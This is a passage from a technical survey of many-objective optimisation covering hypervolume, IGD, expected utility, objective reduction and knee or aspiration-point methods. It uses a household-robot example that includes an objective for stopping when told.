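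For a fixed number of objectives m, Chan's algorithm is the best general method for computing hypervolume, taking about N^(m/3) steps for N points, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten objectives, doubling the number of points multiplies the time by about ten. Guerreiro and colleagues found no available implementation of it. For seven or more objectives, they recommend other programs, including WFG, whose worst-case time grows at least as fast as N^(m/2). For 100 points and ten objectives, N^(m/3) is about 5 million and N^(m/2) is 10 billion.

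Hypervolume calculations can also run out of memory. *Approximation of Box Decomposition Algorithm for Fast Hypervolume-Based Multi-Objective Optimization* (Watanabe, 2025) discusses a method that speeds up repeated calculations by dividing the space into boxes and storing them. With ten objectives, its worst-case memory use grows like m·N⁵, where m is the number of objectives and N is the number of points. For 100 points, that is about 100 billion. Watanabe still describes these calculations as a significant bottleneck in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose each expensive evaluation.

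### Estimating hypervolume by sampling

A faster method is to scatter random points over a box that contains the whole set and calculate the share that at least one policy dominates. The number of points needed for a given margin of error, measured as a share of the box, doesn't depend on the number of objectives.

Selection depends on each policy's own contribution to the hypervolume, which is much smaller than the total. These contributions don't overlap, so if the box has volume 1, the contributions of N policies average at most 1/N. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that distinguishing one contribution takes about N² samples, or around a million for 1,000 policies.

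They compared sampling with two exact methods on sets of 1,000 points. The exact methods' running times grew exponentially with the number of objectives.

| Objectives | Exact methods compared with sampling | With a margin of error five times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact faster | Exact faster |
| 6 | About equal | Exact faster |
| 8 | Sampling clearly faster | Exact no slower |
| 10 | Sampling clearly faster | Sampling faster |

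The last column is Allmendinger and colleagues' estimate, based on sampling taking 25 times as long. It is more relevant to selection because the measured runs stopped sampling once the confidence interval was 0.005 wide. That is at least five times the average contribution, which is too coarse to tell which of two typical points contributes more.

Sampling can also miss the region a set dominates. Suppose ten specialist robots each score 10 on a different objective and 2 on the other nine. With the reference point at zero, together they dominate only about four millionths of the box that runs from 0 to 10 on every objective. A sample of 10,000 random points from that box would probably include none in the dominated region.

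The total hypervolume can be approximated efficiently, but Bringmann and Friedrich prove that approximating a single solution's contribution is NP-hard, even to within a very large factor. Their sampling method is still often fast in practice. It shrinks the box around each solution to the region that the solution might dominate alone, then samples all these boxes in rounds and drops any solution whose contribution is clearly not the smallest. On their benchmarks, it handled 10,000 solutions with 100 objectives in a few seconds.

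### HypE

Even with exact values, removing the smallest contributor first can be a mistake when we need to remove more than one candidate. Suppose we can keep only one of the brisk, balanced and careful robots. We remove the balanced robot first because it has the smallest contribution, and the robot we end up keeping covers an area of 20, whereas the balanced robot alone would have covered 25.

Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *HypE*, avoid this by estimating how much hypervolume would be lost through a candidate a if k candidates were removed, a and k − 1 others chosen at random:

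loss(a) = H₁ + (α₂/2)H₂ + … + (αₖ/k)Hₖ

Here Hᵢ is the volume that a dominates together with exactly i − 1 others, and αᵢ is the probability that all of those others are removed too. Dividing by i splits the loss equally among the i solutions. If two of the three robots must be removed, α₂ is 1/2. The brisk robot shares an area of 6 with only the balanced one, so its expected loss is 10 + 6/4 = 11.5. The careful robot's expected loss is the same. The balanced robot shares an area of 6 with each of the others, so its expected loss is 9 + 12/4 = 12. HypE therefore removes the brisk and careful robots, one after the other, and keeps the balanced one.

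In 100,000 random cases with three objectives, where five of ten solutions had to be removed, this rule found the best subset 60% of the time, compared with 45% for repeatedly removing the smallest contributor. With four or more objectives, HypE estimates the volumes by sampling. Estimates are enough because selection depends only on the order of the candidates. In a small test with ten solutions and three objectives, 10,000 samples put 97% of pairs in the right order.

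Bader and Zitzler compared HypE with other algorithms on 17 problems with 2 to 50 objectives. For each algorithm and problem, they counted how many of the others did significantly better. HypE's total was 76, compared with 413 for SPEA2, 421 for NSGA-II and 626 for a version that chose at random within layers. However, they measured success by hypervolume, which HypE is designed to maximise and the others are not. In the main comparison, every algorithm also ran for the same number of rounds, although a round of HypE takes longer.

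### How the reference point changes the ranking

The choice of measure affects most of the comparisons in this field, including the conflicting results described earlier for a plain sum of the objectives. Hypervolume is commonly used, but its ranking of two sets can depend on where the reference point is.

Measured from (0, 0), the specialist pair, brisk (10, 2) and careful (2, 10), has a hypervolume of 36, and a single all-rounder at (7, 7) has 49. Measured from (−10, −10), the pair has 336 and the all-rounder 289. The pair has the larger hypervolume once the reference point is more than about 2.2 below zero on both objectives. A distant reference point favours extreme solutions, because it lengthens the short sides of their boxes by a larger proportion.

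With ten objectives, the same comparison is between the ten specialists above and a single all-rounder that scores 7 on everything. Measured from zero, the all-rounder's hypervolume is about 6,700 times that of all ten specialists together. The specialists would have the larger hypervolume only if the reference point were more than about 48 below zero, a distance nearly five times the range of scores.

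The size of a difference is also hard to interpret, because hypervolume multiplies one length per objective. Suppose one policy is 0.9 above the reference point on every objective and another is 0.7 above. Their hypervolumes differ by a factor of 1.65 with two objectives and about 56 with sixteen, although the gap on each objective is the same. This matters when interpreting results such as Park and Sung's test with sixteen objectives. For single policies, taking the m-th root of the hypervolume removes the effect and gives a ratio of 1.29 in both cases. For larger sets, it at least returns the values to the scale of one objective.

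Hypervolume is less neutral than its agreement with dominance suggests. In *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger, Bader and colleagues point out that it has a specific built-in preference, and propose weighting parts of objective space differently to express other preferences. The built-in preference is also hard to determine. Guerreiro and colleagues report that researchers know exactly where the N points that maximize hypervolume lie only for straight fronts with two objectives, and that little is known even for three.

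### Inverted generational distance

The error used in earlier sections is called inverted generational distance, or IGD. It is the average distance from points on the front to the nearest solution in the set. A set has a low IGD if it is close to the front and covers all of it. Calculating IGD requires knowing the front or having a good sample of it, which is usually possible only for artificial problems.

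A poor sample of the front can give a dominated set a better IGD than the set that dominates it. Suppose the front consists of (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10), but the sample contains only the first and last. The set {(6, 2), (2, 6)} has an IGD of 4. The set {(6, 5), (5, 6)} dominates it but has a worse IGD of 5, because its members are farther from the two sampled points. Adding (7, 7) to the sample changes the averages to 4.37 and 4.08, so the dominating set then has the better IGD.

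With ten objectives, any sample of practical size leaves out most of the front. The sample may also favour one type of algorithm. For example, MOEA/D scored almost perfectly with 15 objectives because the score was based on distances from its own target points.

### Expected utility

Expected utility is the average satisfaction of users who each choose the best policy in the set for themselves. With weighted sums, it is

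EU = E[max over policies π of w₁V₁(π) + … + wₘVₘ(π)]

where E averages over random weight vectors w. It measures directly how useful a set is to its users, but researchers must assume both the form of the preferences and how common each one is. Chand and Wagner (2015), in *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*, describe a related family, the R-indicators, which also compare sets by means of utility functions.

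If preferences are weighted sums, policies outside the convex coverage set do not raise expected utility. Adding the balanced robot at (5, 5) to the brisk and careful ones raises the hypervolume by 9 but leaves the expected utility at 8. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) describes a similar measure that uses a Tchebycheff function instead of a weighted sum. This measure does count such policies, but it needs an ideal point.

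With many objectives, the assumed distribution of weights can hide whole groups of users. An owner prefers a specialist to the all-rounder only if one objective has more than 5/8 of the weight. If all weight vectors are equally likely, 75% of owners prefer a specialist with two objectives, but only about 0.15% do with ten. Under that assumption, removing every specialist from a ten-objective set would hardly change the average, even if most real owners cared mainly about the robot stopping when told.

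### Sparsity

Multi-objective reinforcement learning often reports sparsity alongside hypervolume. To calculate it, we sort the N policies' scores on each objective, square the gaps between neighbouring scores, add the squares over all m objectives and divide by N − 1. A lower value means the scores are closer together or more evenly spaced. Park and Sung argue that combining low sparsity with high hypervolume helps avoid sets of policies that do well on only a few objectives.

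Sparsity requires no knowledge of the front, but it means little alone. The brisk and careful robots have a sparsity of 128, and adding the balanced one lowers it to 34, but two poor, nearly identical robots at (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a sparsity of only 2. Sparsity also depends on the units, because an objective with ten times the range contributes a hundred times as much.

Sparsity has the same weakness as NSGA-II's crowding distance, because policies with neighbouring scores on one objective may be far apart on the others. If 100 policies have random scores between 0 and 1 on ten objectives, neighbouring scores on any one objective are about 0.01 apart on average. Sparsity is therefore very low, even though a policy is typically more than 0.5 from its nearest neighbour when distance is measured across all ten objectives.

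### Dominance move

Li and Yao's dominance move compares two sets directly by measuring the smallest total improvement, summed over objectives and policies, that would let one set weakly dominate every member of the other. Robot A needs to gain only 0.1 to dominate robot B, while B would need to gain 54 to dominate A. The measure reflects closeness to the front, spread, evenness and the number of solutions, and it requires neither a reference point nor a sample of the front.

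Li and Yao designed the dominance move partly to improve on the ε-indicator, which considers only the largest single shortfall. Suppose one solution is better than another by 1 on nine objectives and worse by 1 on the tenth. The ε-indicator is 1 in both directions, so it shows no difference, whereas the dominance move is 1 for the first solution and 9 for the second.

Li and Yao gave an efficient method for calculating dominance move, but only for two objectives. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization*, calculate it for more objectives with mixed-integer programming, a technique for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. They tested their method with up to 30 objectives. An earlier approach had failed beyond about 20 solutions per set, because any solution could be responsible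 for covering any group of solutions in the other set. With 20 solutions in each set, there are about 21 million combinations.

Lopes and colleagues count not having to rescale objectives as an advantage of dominance move. However, the measure adds up improvements on different objectives, so the units still determine how much each objective counts. When each set contains a single policy, comparing the two dominance moves ranks the policies the same way as comparing the plain sums of their scores.

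### One comparison, several winners

The table compares the specialists with the all-rounder on each measure except sparsity, which is undefined for a single policy. For IGD, we assume that the front consists of exactly these policies.

| Measure | 2 objectives: specialists | 2 objectives: all-rounder | 10 objectives: specialists | 10 objectives: all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from 0 (higher is better) | 36 | **49** | 41,984 | **282 million** |
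| Hypervolume from −10 (higher is better) | **336** | 289 | 475 billion | **2,016 billion** |
| IGD (lower is better) | **1.9** | 3.9 | **1.4** | 13.9 |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | **8** | 7 | 4.3 | **7** |
| Dominance move needed (lower is better) | **5** | 6 | 45 | **30** |

With two objectives, hypervolume measured from zero and expected utility rank the sets in opposite orders. With ten, they give the same order, but IGD gives a different one because ten of the eleven points on the front are specialists. In three of the five rows, the winning set changes between two and ten objectives, although the policies follow the same pattern. A measure that gives sensible results with two objectives may therefore rank a different kind of set first with ten.

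### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison should give hypervolume for at least two reference points, one near the worst acceptable scores and one further away, and state both points and any rescaling. For IGD, it should explain where the sample of the front came from. For expected utility, it should state the distribution of weights and give separate results for users who care mainly about one objective. If the user wants only part of the front, the measures should cover only that part. The comparison should include at least one measure that none of the competing algorithms is designed to optimise.

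Set size also affects the comparison, because adding a policy can never lower hypervolume or expected utility. A method that returns 60 policies therefore has an advantage over one that returns ten. Researchers can correct for this by using the same rule to reduce all sets to the same size. They should also report the number of evaluations, the computing time, the variation between repeated runs, and the result of random search, which has sometimes beaten NSGA-II.

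Finally, a comparison should list each set's best and worst score on every objective. The list takes only m lines and requires no reference point, weights or knowledge of the front. For the household robot, it would show if no policy in the set reliably stops when told.

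## The case for fewer objectives

Three objectives are easier to handle than ten for every search method and quality measure described so far, so the simplest remedy may be to use fewer objectives. Supporters of this approach argue that designers often list more objectives than a problem has. According to Vázquez, Fernández Torres and colleagues (2017), in *MILP Method for Objective Reduction in Multi-objective Optimization*, most multi-objective problems contain so much redundancy that some objectives, and occasionally most of them, can be removed without changing which solutions dominate which. They work in chemical engineering, where an environmental assessment of a plant may have separate indicators for effects such as global warming, acidification and ozone depletion.

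Some objectives are redundant by construction. Suppose the robot's manufacturer adds a sixth objective, the owner's yearly bill for damage and injuries, which depends only on breakages and collisions and never falls when either rises. If one robot is at least as good as another on both, its bill is no higher, so any robot that was dominated under the first five objectives is still dominated under all six. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) proves that adding a non-decreasing function of two existing objectives does not change the set of Pareto-optimal solutions, and uses this result to build test problems with any number of redundant objectives.

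Whether an objective is redundant depends on the problem, not on the decision maker's preferences. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) distinguishes redundant objectives from irrelevant and hidden ones, which do depend on those preferences. For example, collisions with pets are irrelevant to a decision maker who has no pets, even if no other objective predicts them. A hidden objective matters to the decision maker but is missing from the list.

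### Dropping and merging

A designer can reduce the number of objectives by dropping some or merging them. Dropping leaves the remaining objectives in their original units, such as breakages per year, but the search then ignores the dropped objective. If two robots tie on everything else and one leaks far more private information, a search without the privacy objective may return either.

Merging combines several objectives into one number, such as a weighted average, so each still has some influence. The designer must decide how much each objective counts, and the merged number can hide large differences. A robot that scores 8 on property safety and 0 on privacy has the same average as one that scores 4 on both. The traffic controller's single pollution score in the first section had this problem.

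Environmental engineers often merge objectives by having a panel of experts set a weight for each kind of impact, leaving two objectives, cost and a total environmental score. Vázquez and colleagues warn that dropping or merging objectives without checking can change which solutions dominate which.

### Testing whether dominance survives

One solution weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective. In *Are All Objectives Necessary?*, Brockhoff and Zitzler (2006) proposed that two sets of objectives do not conflict if they produce the same weak dominance relation between solutions. A designer can therefore drop an objective if the remaining ones produce the same relation as the full set.

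Take four robots with three objectives, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Robot | Usefulness | Property safety | People safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| H | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The robots rank E, F, G, H on usefulness and in the opposite order on property safety, so these two objectives alone ensure that no robot dominates another. People safety can therefore be dropped without any error, whatever its values.

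Dropping property safety does change the relation. Robot E now beats F on both remaining objectives, although F leads by 3 on property safety. Robot G likewise beats H, which also leads by 3 on property safety. Brockhoff and Zitzler measure such errors with an allowance δ, which works like the ε in ε-dominance. A shorter list has an error of at most δ if, whenever x is at least as good as y on every objective kept,

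Vᵢ(x) + δ ≥ Vᵢ(y) on every objective i in the full list

The error is therefore the largest lead that the shorter list ignores when it ranks a pair.

| Objective dropped | New rankings | Error δ |
|---|---|---|
| People safety | None | 0 |
| Property safety | E above F, G above H | 3 |
| Usefulness | G and H each above E and F | 7 |

A designer can fix the largest acceptable error and look for the shortest list of objectives, or fix the length and look for the smallest error. For these robots, an error limit below 7 requires two objectives, because keeping any single objective gives an error of 7. *Objective Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization* treats the choice of list as a multi-objective problem and uses NSGA-II to produce a front of lists for the user to choose from.

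Brockhoff and Zitzler proved that finding the shortest list of objectives without error is NP-hard, and Vázquez and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the set covering problem. For every pair of mutually non-dominated solutions, the list must keep at least one objective on which the first is better and at least one on which the second is better. The search is still manageable for most lists of objectives, since ten objectives have only 1,023 non-empty subsets and twenty have about a million.

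Removing exactly redundant objectives before looking for approximate reductions can be a mistake. Vázquez and colleagues point out that two objectives may be interchangeable in the full list, yet one may give a much smaller error than the other once more objectives are removed. They recommend looking for approximate reductions among all the original objectives unless the list is very long.

Brockhoff and Zitzler reported substantial reductions in the number of objectives on four well-known test problems. Their later *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2009) also applied the method to radar waveform design, both to help people choose a solution and to improve the search.

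### What an exact reduction leaves unsolved

An exact reduction leaves the dominance relation unchanged, so dominance ranks candidates no better than before. If 94 of 100 candidates are non-dominated on ten objectives, the same 94 are non-dominated on the shorter list, and NSGA-II would sort all 100 into the same layers.

With fewer objectives, hypervolume is faster to compute, plots are easier to read, and a lattice of reference directions needs far fewer directions. An approximate reduction can also add selection pressure, because it ranks some pairs of candidates that dominance on the full set of objectives left unranked. However, each new ranking ignores at least one dropped objective on which the lower-ranked candidate was better.

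The test also applies only to the solutions examined. Suppose the search later produces a robot with scores (8, 1, 10), which is safer around people than any of the four. If safety around people has been dropped as an objective, robot E beats the new robot on both remaining objectives and eliminates it, even though the new robot leads by 6 points on safety.

Small samples make this mistake likely. With ten independent objectives, dropping one creates a new ranking in a random pair with probability 1/2⁸ − 1/2⁹, or 1/512. Ten random solutions form 45 pairs, so there is at least a 91% chance that no pair changes and the dropped objective looks exactly redundant, even though it is independent of the other nine. A sample of 100 solutions forms 4,950 pairs, with about ten new rankings on average, so the error would probably be noticeable.

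### Correlation and principal components

Another approach looks for objectives that rise and fall together. Deb and Saxena proposed the best-known version in 2005, based on principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. Their procedure runs a search, computes the correlation between every pair of objectives in the resulting population, and finds the principal components. Each component has one entry per objective, and objectives with large entries of opposite sign in the leading components conflict most. The procedure keeps those objectives and discards ones with little influence. It can then repeat the search with the shorter list. Deb and Saxena applied it to problems with up to 50 objectives.

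Across the four robots, property safety correlates with people safety at 0.63. Usefulness correlates with property safety at −0.97 and with people safety at −0.81. The first principal component explains 87% of the variation, and its largest positive and negative entries are for usefulness and property safety. The procedure therefore keeps those two objectives and drops people safety, as the dominance test did.

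The two approaches can also disagree. Suppose ten robots have property and people safety scores of (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (8, 8), then (10, 8) and (8, 10). Their usefulness scores run from 10 for the first robot down to 1 for the last. All ten are non-dominated, and the two safety objectives have a correlation of 0.95. The principal component rule drops property safety and keeps the other two objectives. The eighth robot then dominates the ninth, because it is equally safe around people and slightly more useful, even though the ninth has the best property safety.

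The two kinds of safety conflict only between the last two of the ten robots, and an owner who cares most about safety would be choosing between those two. Correlation averages over the whole population, so it can miss a conflict confined to one part of the front. The population may also be far from the front. Computing correlations only from non-dominated candidates does little to protect against this, because every candidate can be non-dominated within ten rounds, as Purshouse and Fleming found.

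Low correlation does not show that an objective is necessary either. In the table of four robots, people safety would be redundant whatever its correlation with the other objectives. Vázquez and colleagues therefore object that Deb and Saxena's method cannot guarantee that dominance is preserved and doesn't measure how much of it is lost. A designer can partly address this objection by using correlations to propose a shorter list of objectives and then computing the list's δ.

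Later methods relax the assumption that objectives are linearly related. Deb and Saxena themselves developed versions for nonlinear relationships. *Offline and Online Objective Reduction via Gaussian Mixture Model Clustering* (2022) groups objectives by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and reports good results on fronts with and without redundant dimensions. Vázquez and colleagues describe a merging method by Cheung and Liu, which forms a few weighted combinations of the objectives, choosing weights that make the combinations conflict as much as possible.

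### Learning a shorter reward list

Park and Sung brought merging to reinforcement learning. Most reduction methods are designed for a fixed set of data, but the rewards a program collects change as its policy improves. Their method therefore learns how to merge the rewards while the policy is training.

At each step, it replaces the reward list r, with m entries, by a shorter list

f(r) = Ar

where A is a table of numbers with q rows and m columns, and q is smaller than m. Each row gives the weights for one merged reward. The program then trains on the merged rewards with an ordinary multi-objective method. Because the map is linear, applying it at every step has the same effect as applying it to the total, so a policy with return vector V(π) has merged returns AV(π). A curved map would not generally have this property.

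Park and Sung require every entry of the matrix A to be positive, and prove that any policy π that is Pareto optimal for the merged rewards is then Pareto optimal for the original ones. If some policy π′ dominated π on the original objectives, the difference V(π′) − V(π) would have no negative entries and at least one positive entry. Multiplying it by any row of A would give a positive number, so π′ would be better than π on every merged reward, and π could not be Pareto optimal for them.

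The same argument works with some zeros in A, as long as every column contains a positive number. Dropping an objective makes its column all zeros, so the proof fails, as in the earlier case of two robots that tie on every objective kept. Principal components usually have entries of both signs, so they have no such guarantee.

The theorem alone does not prevent a poor choice of A. A single row of positive weights satisfies it, but that is just a weighted sum, and a search with it need return only one policy. To preserve more of the original information, Park and Sung train a second function g to reconstruct the original rewards from the merged ones. They choose A and g to reduce the average squared error

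E‖g(Ar) − r‖²

which is lower when the merged rewards contain enough information to recover the originals. They also require each row of A to add up to one, so that every merged reward is a weighted average.

They tested the method on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, with five objectives merged into three, and on traffic control, with sixteen merged into four. Hypervolume rose by a factor of 8.3 on the first task and 37.9 on the second. Taking the m-th root, as before, gives factors of about 1.53 and 1.26 per objective. The traffic improvement is smaller by this measure, though a gain of about a quarter on every objective would still be considerable.

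The results are trimmed averages over six of eight training runs. Trimming stops one unusual run from dominating the average but hides how often training fails badly. When Park and Sung removed the positivity requirement, hypervolume was zero, meaning no policy beat the reference point on every objective. A negative entry can help explain this kind of failure, because if avoiding breakages has a negative weight in a merged reward, the program can raise that reward by breaking more things.

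### Trade-offs that become unreachable

The theorem guarantees that the policies found this way are on the front, but not that they cover it. To see which policies can be missed, suppose the household robot's five objectives are merged into three as follows.

| Merged reward | Usefulness | Breakages | Collisions | Privacy | Stopping when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
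| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An owner can now set only three weights, u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are non-negative and add up to one. The weight that original objective k receives is

u₁A₁ₖ + u₂A₂ₖ + u₃A₃ₖ

This is an average of the numbers in column k, so it can't be above the largest of them or below the smallest. For stopping when told, the maximum is 0.30, which the owner reaches by putting all the weight on the third merged reward. Half of the total then goes to privacy, whether or not the owner wants that. An owner who doesn't care about privacy must still give it a weight of at least 0.05.

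The lost trade-offs can include policies that some owners would clearly prefer. Suppose one robot scores 10 on stopping and 5 on everything else, while another scores 2 on stopping and 9 on everything else. An owner who gives stopping half the weight would prefer the first, 7.5 to 5.5. On the merged rewards, the first robot scores 5.25, 5.25 and 6.5, and the second scores 8.65, 8.65 and 6.9. The second robot dominates the first, so the search discards the robot this owner wants. Non-linear preferences over the merged rewards would not recover the first robot if they respect dominance.

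The limit gets tighter with more merging. Each of the q rows of A adds up to one, so all its entries add up to q. The largest entries in the m columns therefore add up to at most q, and the average limit is at most q/m. With sixteen objectives merged into four, the average is at most 1/4. A few objectives can have limits close to one, but only if most of the others have very low limits.

Even weights that respect these limits are mostly unreachable. Five weights that add up to one can vary in four dimensions, but three can vary in only two. The reachable combinations therefore form a triangle inside a four-dimensional space, and a random combination would almost never be one of them. This need not matter if the same policy is best for a wide range of weights, or if the objectives in each row rise and fall together. When it does matter, hypervolume may not reveal the loss, because with many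 objectives it can score one balanced policy higher than a set of specialised ones.

A more recent method groups objectives without replacing their rewards with averages. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) first train one policy on all the objectives. They then use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the policy affect its performance, to estimate how well it would adapt to different subsets of objectives. They use these estimates to group objectives that help each other, then train each group together. On three robot-control tasks and Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks, the method outperformed existing ones by 16% on average. Estimating the groups was up to 26 times faster than finding them by full training.

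Their groups also gave results 19% better than random groups or groups based on similar gradients, so the choice of grouping matters. But this solves a different problem from Park and Sung's. It finds objectives that one policy can learn together, and the groups alone don't show an owner the trade-offs between objectives in different groups.

### Conflicts that are rare in the data

Every method in this section uses observed scores to select which objectives to remove or merge, so it can miss a conflict that rarely appears in those scores. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has learned to ignore stop commands, which lets it finish more chores. A sample of 100 robots has about a 90% chance of containing no such robot. A 95% chance of including one requires a sample of about 3,000.

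Dropping the objective can then make the conflict common. Nearly all the robots seen so far stop when told, so the objective seems to add nothing. Once it is dropped, a robot that ignores stop commands scores higher on usefulness and is no longer penalized for ignoring them. The search will select it and produce more like it, and the data that justified dropping the objective will no longer describe the population.

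The reconstruction loss has a similar weakness. If the robot receives −1 for ignoring a stop command in one step out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise, always guessing the average gives a squared error of about 0.001. If the reward for usefulness is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the same strategy gives an error of 0.25. Losing all information about usefulness therefore adds about 250 times as much to the loss as losing all information about stopping, even if the owner considers stopping far more important. Scaling up the stopping reward would change this, but the designer would first have to know that stopping matters.

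An objective can also look constant because of how the designer measures it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which studies training language models on several objectives, uses a harmlessness score that was 0.999 out of 1 before training. By the dominance test, dropping this score would change almost nothing. But the classifier that produces it detects toxic language and does not check whether the model complies with unsafe requests. A model could become more willing to give dangerous help in polite language without lowering the score, so the flat score is not evidence that safety and helpfulness never conflict.

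Rescaling such scores creates the opposite problem. If an objective ranges only from 0.998 to 1, dividing by its observed range turns a trivial difference into the largest possible one. Vázquez and colleagues recommend using the known minimum and maximum instead, where available. For rare failures, those limits should be based on the worst possible outcome, even if it is absent from the sample.

A designer can reduce the risk by continuing to measure every original objective and recomputing δ as the search finds new solutions. If a dropped objective starts to distinguish those solutions, the designer can restore it. This adds little work when each trial already produces the scores, but it cannot detect a failure that the trials never provoke. The robot's trials therefore need to include stop commands given in the middle of chores, when the robot would gain by ignoring them.

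## The case for searching only part of the front

A family runs one policy on its household robot, and a manufacturer will probably offer only a few. Covering a ten-objective front can take billions of policies, most of which nobody would use. Some researchers therefore argue for searching only for policies that someone is likely to choose. They can find these by using the shape of the front, by asking the user, or by looking for a handful of policies that together do well on every objective.

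### Knee points

Suppose a front contains five robots, each scored on usefulness and on property safety, which is 10 minus the number of vases it breaks in a year.

| Usefulness | Property safety | Distance from the line | Distance after a clumsy robot joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.523 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.28 | **0.542** |
| 8 | 8 | **0.42** | 0.525 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

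Moving from the robot at (8, 8) to gain one more point on either objective means losing three points on the other. Such a solution is called a knee point. Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argue that knees are the most interesting part of a front, because moving away from one brings only a small gain in one objective for a large loss in another.

A common definition uses the line through the two extreme solutions, or the corresponding hyperplane when there are more objectives. We first rescale each score to vᵢ = (Vᵢ − worst)/(best − worst), which puts the extremes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The knee is the solution farthest beyond the line joining them, where the distance is

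(v₁ + v₂ − 1)/√2

The rest of this formula is constant, so the knee is the solution with the highest sum of rescaled scores. With more objectives, the distance is still a weighted sum. Searching for this kind of knee therefore assumes an exchange rate between objectives, set by their ranges.

Another definition scores each robot by how much an owner would lose if it were removed, averaged over all weighted sums of the objectives. The score is 0.25 for the robot at (8, 8), about 0.08 for each extreme and less than 0.01 for the other two.

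*Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reviews how algorithms use these ideas. Some versions of NSGA-II replace the crowding distance with marginal utility, distance from the hyperplane, or the front's angle at each solution. Others widen the dominated region, as in the section on loosened dominance, so that a knee eliminates its neighbours. *sKPNSGA-II* (2020) does this for mission planning. *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-objective Optimization* (Heidari, Qing and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to search for knees.

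### Fronts without a knee, and knees that move

On a flat front every solution is at distance zero from the line, so none is a knee. On a front that bends inwards, every solution between the extremes lies on the wrong side of the line and has a negative distance. In the example of the brisk, balanced and careful robots, the balanced one is at −0.18. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) ignores the sign in its definition, and a program that does the same would pick the balanced robot as the knee. On a quarter circle the definition picks the midpoint, although the front bends no more sharply there than anywhere else.

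Rescaling makes the result independent of units, but a single dominance-resistant solution in the population can still change which robot a knee-driven search recommends. The last column of the table shows the effect of finding a robot with a usefulness of 10.1 that breaks 40 vases a year. The range of property safety grows from 10 to 40, so each vase counts for a quarter as much, and the knee moves from (8, 8) to (9, 5).

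Li and colleagues add that most methods have a parameter with no general rule for setting it, and that some can find only one knee. They also note that marginal utility distinguishes less well between solutions as objectives are added. Their own method can find several knees because it compares each solution's rescaled sum only with those of its neighbours. On 134 test problems, it did about as well as five other methods when there was one knee, and better when there were many.

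In *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp similarly argue for skipping the very steep and very flat parts of a front, which are often near the best value of a single objective. Most users would probably agree, but a hospital might want the robot that stops most reliably when told, and that robot is in one of the skipped parts if the last improvement in reliability requires giving up a lot of usefulness.

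### Aspiration points

A user can instead state a target for each objective, and together these targets form an aspiration point. Much of the literature calls this a reference point, but it is unrelated to the reference point used to calculate hypervolume.

R-NSGA-II sorts candidates into layers as NSGA-II does, but replaces the crowding distance with the distance to the aspiration point a:

d = √[w₁((V₁ − a₁)/R₁)² + … + wₘ((Vₘ − aₘ)/Rₘ)²]

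Here Rᵢ is the range of objective i in the population, and the weights add up to one. Since d is a single number, it can rank any two candidates in a layer, however many objectives there are. The algorithm also thins out candidates that are too close together.

Another version, g-NSGA-II, prefers candidates that meet all the targets or none. This preference weakens quickly as objectives are added, because fewer candidates qualify. If each candidate has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of m targets, the share that meets all or none is 1/2^(m−1), the same as the share of random pairs that dominance can rank.

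*Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared six algorithms that use an aspiration point with three that do not: NSGA-III, MOEA/D and IBEA, which selects by a quality indicator. The test problems had 2 to 10 objectives. Each aspiration point was near the middle or the edge of the front, and was on it, beyond it or short of it. Each algorithm ran 31 times per case.

With two objectives, the algorithms without preferences covered the desired region well because they covered the whole front. As objectives were added, their solutions became sparser and using the aspiration point became more useful. But only three of the six preference-based algorithms reliably performed well: R-NSGA-II, PBEA (a version of IBEA) and MOEA/D-NUMS, which moves MOEA/D's weight vectors towards the target. The other three, including g-NSGA-II, often did worse than algorithms that ignored the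 preferences. The measures favoured solutions close to the stated target, so these results don't show whether the target was a good one.

### Targets that are too modest or out of reach

Suppose the owner of the five robots asks for only (5, 5). The robot at (8, 8) exceeds both targets by 3 points, but with equal weights its distance from the target is 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the robots at (9, 5) and (5, 9). R-NSGA-II would rank both of those above it, because its formula penalises exceeding a target as much as missing it. PBEA avoids this error by scoring solutions mainly on their largest shortfall, which is negative when a solution exceeds every target.

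Unreachable targets cause a different problem. Li and colleagues gave the algorithms a target of (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) on three-objective DTLZ2, a minimisation problem whose objectives cannot go below zero. R-NSGA-II and two other algorithms ended up on the boundary of the front, while g-NSGA-II and PBEA spread over nearly all of it. Only MOEA/D-NUMS worked as intended.

Geometry explains the result for R-NSGA-II. The squared scores on this front add up to 1, so with equal weights and ranges a solution's squared distance from the target is proportional to

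1.12 + 0.4(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

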